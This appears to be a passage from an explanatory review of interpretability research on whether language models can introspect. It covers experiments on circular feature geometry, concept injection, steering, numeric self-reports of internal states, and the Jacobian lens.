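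Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, made the more direct comparison, using eight open models and 5,000 common English nouns. In one task, a model was given a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the other, it was given a noun and freely produced five associated words. After more than 17.5 million trials, the researchers counted two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses, and compared this with the similarity of the same model's activations for the two nouns.

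| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own choices from a list | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of simple word embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

Choosing from a list was far more informative than free association, probably because it makes the model compare every noun with every other. Free responses are spread over so many words that two nouns rarely share enough of them. Asking for many specific comparisons is therefore a better way to recover a geometry from words.

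The figure of 0.74 is more of a problem for relational reports, because other models' activations predict a model's geometry much better than its own answers do. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for new words from the other models and the two simpler systems, they explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the model's own behaviour raised this to 58.7%. Its answers therefore contained only a little information about its geometry beyond what any model trained on similar text would have.

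Maps made by multidimensional scaling also assume that similarity behaves like distance, but the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgments break the rules of distance. One of those rules is that A is as far from B as B is from A. The number study averaged the ratings for both orders of each pair, which would hide any violation of this rule. The comparison of nouns is only correlational, and the researchers suggest changing activations directly to see whether the choices change too.

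### How text holds a circle that no sentence describes

If models learn much the same geometry from text, the text must contain it in some form. Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to associations that depend only on the interval between two months. A little algebra shows why such associations produce a circle. Let c(d) be the strength of the association between months d apart, roughly the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. The table of associations then has c(i − j) in row i and column j.

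If one multiplies this table by a wave that goes once around the year, the result is the same wave on a different scale:

Σⱼ c(i − j) · cos(2πj/12) = λ · cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σ_d c(d) · cos(2πd/12)

This follows from writing j as i − d and expanding the cosine. The terms with a sine cancel because c is the same d months forwards and d months back. The same argument gives the sine wave the same λ. It also applies to waves that go around the year two or more times, where each sine and cosine pair has its own λ.

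A simple word-embedding model stores the patterns with the largest λ and scales each by √λ. For the wave that goes once around the year, this puts month i at

√(λ/6) · (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

which is a point on a circle. This wave usually has the largest λ because nearby months have strong associations and distant months have weak ones. Suppose that c falls in equal steps from 3 for a month with itself to −3 for months half a year apart. Then λ is 14.9 for the yearly wave, 0 for the half-yearly wave and 2 for the wave that repeats every four months.

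In the table of dot products for the weekday ring, each row is also a shifted copy of the one before. The same mathematics can therefore produce the same circle from similarity ratings or word counts. Somebody has to ask for the ratings, while the counts accumulate as people write about ordinary things.

#### Skiing and hurricanes

None of this requires a sentence saying that December is next to January. As reported earlier, the circle remained even when the researchers removed all the co-occurrences between months. They explain this by assuming that many words have their own favourite time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" and "hurricane" it is the other way round. If word i is most common at time tᵢ, its probability at time t is

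P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero and averages out to zero over the year. Averaging over all times gives a co-occurrence between two words that depends only on how far apart their favourite times are. This was the assumption needed for a circle, and now it holds for every seasonal word as well as for the names of months.

The months are then only a few entries in a much larger table. As the number of seasonal words grows, so does λ for the yearly wave, but the associations between months still fill only 144 cells, so deleting them hardly changes the wave. In word statistics from English Wikipedia, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months back in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order.

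The theory covers word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues do not claim a proof for large language models, which also adapt to context. Real text also departs from the ideal. The researchers had to leave "May" out of some of the analysis because it is also a verb. The curve for calendar years has visible kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much text about them.

Still, the result shows that language as a whole can carry distances and shape without describing either. Extracting them took 2.7 billion words and some linear algebra, which is very different from a person reading a report.

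## Answering with a geometry versus describing it

A model may correctly answer "What day is two days after Monday?" or "How do you represent the days of the week?" without having examined its own activations.

The model has to use its representation of Monday to answer "Wednesday", but it does not have to represent that it is doing so. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the same point about sentiment analysis. A model that labels a review as negative reads the label off its hidden states, but nobody takes this as a sign that it introspects on them. The paper compares this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses values in memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

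Someone who asks a model how it represents weekdays is asking for a description, but the model could take one from its training data. For example, Karkada and colleagues state in their abstract that "calendar months organize into a circle" inside language models. A model that has learned from such papers can correctly repeat the claim about itself, much as people can correctly say that their heart has four chambers without having looked.

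### Four criteria for "my weekdays form a circle"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. The description "my weekdays form a circle" could fail any of them.

The description is accurate if it means only that the seven activations are arranged roughly in a circle. If it means that there is a continuous ring, the spokes that Gupta and colleagues found are evidence against it. If it means that the model uses the circle to calculate, it is false for Llama, which adds in base 10.

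A description is grounded only if it depends causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Lindsey's example of a true but ungrounded description is a model calling itself a transformer because it was trained to. A model's description of its weekday representations as a circle is also ungrounded if it was learned only from papers, because the model would give the same description if its own weekdays lay on a straight line.

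Internality requires this causal path to stay inside the model rather than run through text the model has already written. Suppose a model rates the similarity of every pair of days, then concludes that it represents the days as a circle because its ratings put Sunday as close to Monday as Tuesday is. The ratings may reflect its activations to some degree, but anyone who read them could have drawn the same conclusion.

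Metacognitive representation requires the model to register the state as its own before or while describing it. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it produce "love" next. The sentence is true and depends on the state, but the model did not recognise that state before producing the word. In the weekday case, the model would need to represent not only the weekdays in a particular arrangement but also the fact that it represents them that way. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence that models represent their own states like this.

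A shape is also harder to report than a single concept. The ring for the days of the week is a relation between seven activations, which may not all be present. For example, the question "How do you represent the days of the week?" does not name any day. To describe the ring by introspection, a model would have to compare the activations for several days, perhaps by attending to a prompt that lists all seven.

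### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's activations while keeping the question the same. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before a Claude model replied to "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations during the question and the reply.

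To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters for internality because a model that has already written "constellations" could infer the injection from its own text. The yes-or-no question is meant to provide evidence of metacognitive representation, since a push towards the word "constellations" does not by itself produce a "yes".

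Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vectors at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and at a suitable strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

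Singh and colleagues object that these trials contained only normal and altered states, so "my activations were changed" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often called this an injection, even when told to distinguish the prompt's effect from an injection. In other experiments that Singh and colleagues discuss, models could detect an anomaly without identifying it. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

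Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their own computation. When asked whether a change had occurred, they separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes on the same activations detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was available. A model specially trained to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly. In one of the eight models, the confidence attached to the answer weakly indicated the change, although the answer itself did not.

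Success at such a task can also require very little self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them and asked which one they had altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the model was at chance (11.1%), although a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The finished base model reached 89.6%. But a probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network, so the added vector leaves a detectable trace without any learned self-knowledge. The finished model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

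The two results are compatible because Ferrara's models were smaller and had to say whether anything had changed, while Rubin and colleagues asked for a choice among nine sentences after a very strong push. Both tasks demand far less than describing a weekday ring. A model can report a disturbance by detecting one sign of it, and can name an injected concept by reading one direction, but neither ability implies that the model could say how the seven weekday activations are arranged.

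### How a model says it adds

Injected vectors are artificial, but researchers can also check a model's explanation of an ordinary answer if they have traced the computation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, where features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, where a feature for 6 + 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

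When asked how it got 95, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. This explanation is partly right, because the last-digit path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the model got the 9 in 95 by estimating the whole sum.

Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations people write, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights to produce correct answers, so nothing forced the explanation to match the method. This is one sum in one model, but a model that works out weekdays as Llama does could just as easily produce the explanation that it rotated a circle because a paper had suggested that explanation.

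### Tasks learned without written steps

People have published countless explanations of addition, so a model has plenty to imitate. For *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a team trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks, some of them new, without letting the models write out any steps:

- **Sorting:** put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- **Table lookup:** find the numbers for two symbols in one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the result in a second table. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction.
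- **Grid game:** play on a four-by-four board where a piece can capture only when it moves from certain "hot" squares.
- **Chess:** give the first move of a puzzle's solution.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model to justify it. For every task except chess, they also asked for the rules in a separate conversation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies using the true rules.

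Task accuracy rose during training on all four tasks, but explanation grades for chess and the grid game did not. The models made up reasons, such as a rule that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. They could usually explain sorting, though they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. Even the good explanations of sorting are weak evidence. The model's sorted list was already in its context when it justified the answer, so the explanation could fail the internality criterion.

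A variant of the lookup task shows why accuracy needs a baseline. When the two numbers had to be added instead of subtracted, the trained model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training. The same check would help with the weekday sentence. If a model says that its weekdays form a circle just as often when its activations contain no circle, the statement carries no information about its geometry.

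Written reasoning did not solve the problem. The team trained both models on the grid game again, this time letting them reason in words before each move. Both models learned to play, but Llama still gave incorrect rules and gpt-oss-20b kept saying it did not know them.

Part of the failure may come from difficulty putting what the models learned into words, rather than from a lack of access to it. Long training on chess left the models worse at saying anything coherent about it. Both models are also small, and they learned the tasks so narrowly that they did noticeably worse on slight variations. A model with a broader grasp of a game might explain it better.

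### Reports of decision weights

Models have done much better at reporting how heavily they weigh different considerations in a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights ω between −100 and 100 and preferred the option with the higher score:

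score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
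|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and the weights intended by the researchers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind the choices and the original, untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights behind the choices and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense could not have supplied these answers, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not see their earlier choices, which they had made in other conversations. Training the models to report their preferences even helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. So a model can report several graded quantities in words with moderate precision. A correlation of 0.54 corresponds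 to 29% of the variance, and 0.74 to 55%.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training the model on Macbeth's choices might also have taught it, separately, that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The training would then have changed both the internal state and the report, and the report would be accurate without depending on the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*.

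In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for such a dependence in the open model Qwen3-32B. They repeated the training on choices alone, and the model learned to choose well long before its reports became accurate. At the earlier of the two points they compared, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but only at about 0.25 with the model's own reports. At the later point, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

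Between those two points, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms the model already used to talk about things could now access it. An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter version supports this. The model's reports were poor when training changed all 40 layers, but markedly better when it changed only the first 10, 15 or 20.

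They also measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting, using 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The overlap, measured by cosine similarity, averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. That makes pure bypassing less likely for the accurate reporters, although much of the machinery could still be separate. Decision weights are also easier to report than the ring because they have everyday names like "ceiling height" and the model can state each one as a number, whereas a ring has no meaning in the task the model is carrying out.

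### Changing the state and keeping the text

The most direct test of grounding is to alter the internal state, keep the text fixed, and see whether the description changes to match. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for single numbers inside small models in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to report the activity of one neuron at a given word, or how much one token attended to another. They trained Gemma 2 2B to report whether an SAE feature was active.

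After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports closely followed the natural values on new text. The researchers then replaced the values during the run. For early layers and words near the question, the reports partly followed the new values, with correlations as high as 0.86 for neurons in layer 2. For late layers and words further back, they were no better than chance. In those cases, the model had learned to predict the value from the surrounding text instead of reading the neuron, which a test on natural values alone would not have revealed.

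The team then included replaced values in the training and minimised

w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on replaced values) + β · (drift from the original model)

This largely fixed the problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali when the model had learned the task on English. But the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers absent from the training. When the researchers identified SAE features by their verbal labels, reports on new features were right only for natural values, which again suggests bypassing. Tang and colleagues concede that their model translates a value directly into a report, and that a critic could call it just a probe. It would not meet Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation.

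Nobody appears to have run this test on a feature manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the weekday curve while keeping the text fixed, but they measured which day the model named, not how it described the curve. The injection experiments collected self-descriptions, but they changed the strength of a concept or added a disturbance rather than moving activations along a curve.

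A test of position would be easier to build. Researchers could shift the model's character count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to 35 and ask the model how far along the line it is. If the answer moved to 35, it would be grounded in the count. However, it would still be a first-order readout, because the model would be using a false count to make a mistaken statement about the line.

Changing the shape would separate the two kinds of answer better, because the facts about the week would stay the same. Researchers could give the model a text that lists all seven days, spread the activations along an open arc so that Sunday no longer sits next to Monday, and ask the model how its representations of the days are arranged. A description grounded in the activations would change from a loop to a line with two ends, while one remembered from papers would still describe a circle. As a control,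 researchers could push the activations equally far in unrelated directions.

The change would have to leave each day recognisable, which is difficult on this ring. If Tuesday's activation moved to Friday's place, later layers would probably treat the word as "Friday", and the model's statements about Tuesday would be wrong for that reason. But later layers respond so little to small movements near a day that the new shape might disappear before the model began to answer. Tang and colleagues raise a related worry about networks that compensate for interventions. Researchers would need to probe the later layers to confirm that the altered shape was still there when the model wrote its description.

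## Self-reports of graded internal states

A model would have to compare seven activations to describe the ring in which it represents the weekdays. Reporting how strongly one thing is present should be easier, because the answer depends only on how far one activation lies along one direction. People make this kind of report when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Researchers have asked language models to make similar judgments about their moods, their confidence and the strength of vectors added to their activations.

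### Comparing a rating with a projection

The usual experiment starts with a probe. Researchers have a model answer the same questions in two contrasting ways, such as sadly and happily, and subtract one average activation from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction v. For any activation h, the projection

s = h·v

measures how far the state lies towards the happy end. The researchers then ask the model to rate its happiness and check whether the ratings rise with s.

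A cheerful conversation could raise both numbers independently, so a correlation between them doesn't show that the rating depends on the state. The researchers therefore also steer the model, replacing h with h + αv for several values of α. If the rating depends on the state, it should rise and fall with α.

However, a rating can follow α without describing the model's own state. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) injected gratitude or a sense of lacking control into language models that stood in for human survey respondents. Answers to a question that checked for the intended feeling changed steadily as the injection grew stronger, but the models were answering as the people they simulated. Strong steering also damaged the answers. At the highest strength, only 72% were usable in the gratitude experiment and 77% in the lack-of-control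 experiment.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected an emotion vector into a model while it reported its own state and, as a control, while it judged a neutral passage written by someone else. If the vector only makes the word "fear" more likely, the model should also name fear when judging the passage. With fear injected at the higher of two doses, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of its self-reports and 7.5% of its judgments of the passage. But models named the injected emotion more often in self-reports than in judgments of the passage in only six of 20 combinations of model setup, dose and emotion (sadness or fear). The models rarely reported injected pain. At the higher dose, they often stopped answering the question and wrote as if they were in the injected state, which makes a report hard to distinguish from a side effect of the injection.

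### Ratings of four moods

Martorell (2026) initially concluded, in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, that numerical self-reports could help to monitor models. In 40 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, the model's ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with its state before the question. A revised version, *Don't Ask: Understanding What Numeric Self-Reports Measure in Language Models*, covers eight models, with 100 conversations each, and reaches a much less favourable conclusion.

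The eight models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, are three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each conversation had ten turns, with another model playing the user. After every reply, Martorell asked the model to rate one of four states from 0 to 9: wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity. He kept the question and rating out of the conversation so they could not affect later turns.

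The probes passed a reasonable test. Martorell steered the two answers in each pair in opposite directions and had a separate model choose, for example, the happier one. It chose correctly in 63 to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and state being tested.

Models tend to print the same few digits, so Martorell calculated the average rating from the probability p(i) of each digit i:

r = Σ i·p(i)

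In one conversation about moving to a new city, Llama 3.1 8B answered "5" when asked about its happiness, but the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, was 5.29. For wellbeing, this weighted average correlated more strongly with the projection measured after the question (0.44) than the most likely digit did (0.35). Some of the graded signal is therefore present in the model's output probabilities but not in the text that a user reads.

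The table gives averages over the eight models. The first two columns of numbers show how many standard deviations the rating changes when the projection changes by one, after removing the trend over the ten turns. The last column shows how far the rating moved between steering towards one end of the direction and towards the other.

| State | Link with the state before the question | Link with the state after the question | Effect of steering, in points |
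|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

Across all 32 combinations of model and state, the projection before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings within conversations, while the projection after it explained 8.4%.

The ratings were also misleading about the trend over the ten turns. The average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the probe projection fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings and projections also moved in opposite directions for interest and focus.

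### The question changes the state

Martorell measured the effect of asking for a rating by comparing the state at the start of the rating with the state at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The question typically moved the projection by 3.1 standard deviations and reduced the spread of the states to about a fifth of its usual size. Questions about the length of the last reply, or about how happy the user seemed, moved the projection by similar amounts, so the cause is probably the request for a number rather than the subject of the question.

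In principle, a model could recover the earlier state, because attention gives it access to all preceding tokens. Martorell tested this in Llama 3.2 3B by steering only part of the run. Steering only the last reply moved the projection there by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the rating. Steering from the question onwards changed the rating 68 to 104% as much as steering the whole run. Focus was the one partial exception, since steering the entire conversation before the question had 29% of the full effect. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply raised the link with the earlier state only slightly, by at most 0.05.

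The ratings therefore depend mostly on the model's state when it answers, rather than the state the researcher wanted to know about. This may not hold for every quantity. Martorell cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering a factual question and keeps it until someone asks about it.

### Which state a rating measures

Steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Part of the effect may have come from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction used. When Martorell steered Llama 3.2 3B along 20 random directions, seven changed the wellbeing rating more than the probe's wellbeing direction did. For the other three states, the probe's direction had a larger effect than any random one. In the 1B model, the probe's direction beat every random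 one only for wellbeing.

The ratings were also poor at distinguishing one state from another. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, although the probes for those states were almost uncorrelated. A model's rating of itself was linked to its rating of the user nearly as strongly as to its rating of "the assistant" in the third person.

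One plausible explanation is that the models were rating the general mood of the conversation, which anyone reading it could do. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In their experiments, models' reports of their own sampling temperature, another graded quantity, did not meet this standard.

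Larger models gave more varied ratings for the four states, but their ratings did not track the matching probes more closely. The tests used one wording, compressed versions of the models and no reasoning before the answer, so other conditions might give better results. The probes may also measure the mood a reply expresses rather than a separate inner state. The links measured after the question could even be overestimates, since a probe at the start of the answer may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

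### A less confident "no"

In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the model whose confidence weakly indicated an alteration. It answered no in all 94 usable trials with an alteration and all 96 without one, but the confidence it gave was lower on average when there had been an alteration (0.620) than when there had not (0.858).

Ferrara measured both signals with AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC for line breaks. Each trial gets a score g, where a higher score means stronger evidence of an alteration, and ties count as half:

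AUROC = P(g_altered > g_unaltered) + ½·P(g_altered = g_unaltered)

Suppose that a model's confidence in "no" is 50, 60 and 90% in three altered trials and 70, 90 and 95% in three unaltered ones. Lower confidence counts as stronger evidence of an alteration. Of the nine pairs of an altered and an unaltered trial, the altered trial has the lower confidence in seven, the unaltered trial has the lower confidence in one, and one is tied. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Scoring only the model's answer, which is "no" in all six trials, ties all nine pairs and gives an AUROC of 0.5. A model that always answered "yes" would also get 0.5.

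For Qwen, the AUROC was exactly 0.500 for the answer and 0.647 for the confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.572 to 0.723. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this interval suggests, because Qwen had the highest AUROC of the eight models and Ferrara did not correct for choosing it. The next best, GLM-4-9B, had an AUROC of 0.571, and the lower end of its interval was just above 0.5.

Someone who reads "no, with confidence 0.62" could tell that something had changed only after collecting many of the model's answers and finding that its confidence is usually higher. The number can then be used like an instrument reading, even though the sentence containing it is false.

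The lower confidence also doesn't show that the model registered the change. An alteration could disrupt the computation and make the model less sure of everything. Ferrara calls such a direct effect on the output first-order leakage, as opposed to access, where one part of the computation reads the state of another. Ferrara planned to separate the two by checking whether models still detected alterations too weak to affect their output, but the models detected alterations too rarely overall to estimate this. It would help to ask the model, under the same alterations, how confident it is about an unrelated fact. If that confidence fell just as much, the original drop would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

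### Judging the strength of an injection

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B how strongly a concept had been injected. They added a unit-length concept vector multiplied by a coefficient, and asked the model to call the injection weak, moderate, strong or very strong. In the best setting, the model was right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

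The 70% figure is poor evidence that the model can judge strength, because that setting had a fixed coefficient of 9 and the right answer was always "moderate". A model that gave this answer every time, without detecting anything, would have scored 100%. Across all settings, accuracy was only 18.3%, though this may be partly because incoherent answers counted as wrong.

When asked to identify the injected concept from ten options, the model was right 18.2% of the time in the best setting, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers injected two concepts at once, it never named both.

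A revised version of the study, *Detecting the Disturbance*, uses a better test. Hahami and colleagues injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences and asked Llama which sentence had the stronger one. Always giving the same answer would score only at chance if each sentence gets the stronger vector equally often. Llama did far better than chance, but only when the vectors were injected into early layers. The earlier test had found the highest accuracy with injections into later layers, which is another reason to distrust that test.

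The revised study also found that injections made the model more likely to answer yes in general, even when asked whether the Earth is flat. This could fully explain its apparent success when asked whether it had detected an injection. Having the model choose between two sentences also avoids this problem.

The size of the injection probably matters a lot. Rubin and colleagues estimate that a coefficient of 5 at layer 2 of this model makes the added vector about twice as long as a typical activation. After an injection at that layer, Hahami and colleagues found that all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. They attribute the model's success to ordinary processing that responds to anything unusual, rather than to a special mechanism for introspection.

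A model can therefore respond to the length of an added vector without identifying its direction. Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) after repeating Lindsey's injection experiment on large open models. For curved features, length is less informative than direction. For example, a model with access only to the distance from the centre of the weekday ring could distinguish a firm "Tuesday" from a tentative one, but not Tuesday from Friday.

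### What a perfect rating would leave out

If a model could rate its position along any direction without error, its ratings would be nearly enough to report the character count, because the curve that represents the count has two ends and a single number gives the position on it. The rating scale would just need more than ten steps.

A closed loop is different. Imagine a continuous ring for the time of year and a rating f(θ) that changes smoothly with the angle θ. Let

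D(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

The difference between the ratings of two opposite positions on the ring keeps its size but changes sign after half a turn. If the rating changes without jumps, this difference must be zero somewhere in between, so two opposite positions have the same rating. For example, a rating of how summery the state is might give April and October the same number. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 gives each a different number, but the rating then jumps between December and January, which are neighbours on the ring.

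The usual comparison with a projection can also mislead. If a model correctly reports the day on the ideal weekday ring as a number from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the correlation between these numbers and the projection onto the Monday direction is −0.35. A researcher who looked only at that correlation would wrongly conclude that the model reports the day poorly.

Ratings on a single scale also cannot reproduce the distances between days on the ring. For any three points on such a scale, the largest distance equals the sum of the other two. On the ring, Monday is 1.56 from Wednesday and Wednesday is 1.56 from Friday, but Monday is only 1.95 from Friday, not 3.12.

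Two ratings along perpendicular directions would solve both problems. If each coordinate from −1 to 1 becomes a whole number from 0 to 9, rounding changes the angle by at most about 9 degrees, much less than the 51 degrees between neighbouring days. The same approach might work for moods. Martorell cites a paper by Sun and colleagues (2026) on a circular geometry of emotions in a space with two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal. A happiness rating alone would give only one of the two coordinates.

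Two ratings could recover a circle only if each measured its own direction. If both mostly followed the general mood of the conversation, the reported points would fall near a line, however the states were arranged. The ratings Martorell collected have this weakness, so asking current models of this size for more ratings would probably not recover a circle.

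## The share of an activation that is ready to be put into words

Martorell picked four directions in advance and checked whether a model's ratings followed them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the words instead. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. Most of an activation lies outside these directions. The small part that follows them nevertheless does much of the work when a model has to report something or reason about it. (Gurnee was also first author of the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

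### A direction for every word

The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose that researchers change an activation at layer ℓ and token position t very slightly. The change travels through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one slope for each pair of an earlier entry and a final entry. The team computed it over 1,000 stretches of text, each 128 tokens long, and took the average:

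J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and applies W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses at the end to score every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a ranked list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token. J_ℓ is an average over unrelated texts, so it favours directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word over those that do so only in one sentence. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J_ℓ and works well only in later layers.

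Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In its middle layers, "spider" ranks high in the lens, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

### At most a tenth of the variance

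A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the word directions together can reproduce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that can be built from a few word directions, usually up to 25, with positive strengths. The decomposition resembles an SAE's, but its dictionary comes from the vocabulary instead of from training.

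They added directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would, which typically happened at about 25 directions in the middle layers. Those directions never explained more than 10% of the variance among activations, after subtracting what an equally large set of random directions explained. For vectors that represent single concepts, recorded much as in Lindsey's injection experiments, the median share was 6 to 7%.

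Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the share as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. This wording is looser than the team's measurement, which was a share of variance. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, points out that a share of variance is neither a share of the dimensions nor a share of the information. Variance also doesn't show what a direction does. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction the lens selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and only the first affects the output. The lens will pick the first, which holds 1/101 of the variance, or about 1%.

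### Report, control and reasoning

The researchers tested reports by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the direction for the model's choice with the direction for another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, and scaled both to the same length. Swaps along the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, and swaps along the remainder succeeded in 5%. When the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values throughout the network, the remainder's success rate fell to zero, so it had affected the report only by changing those word directions.

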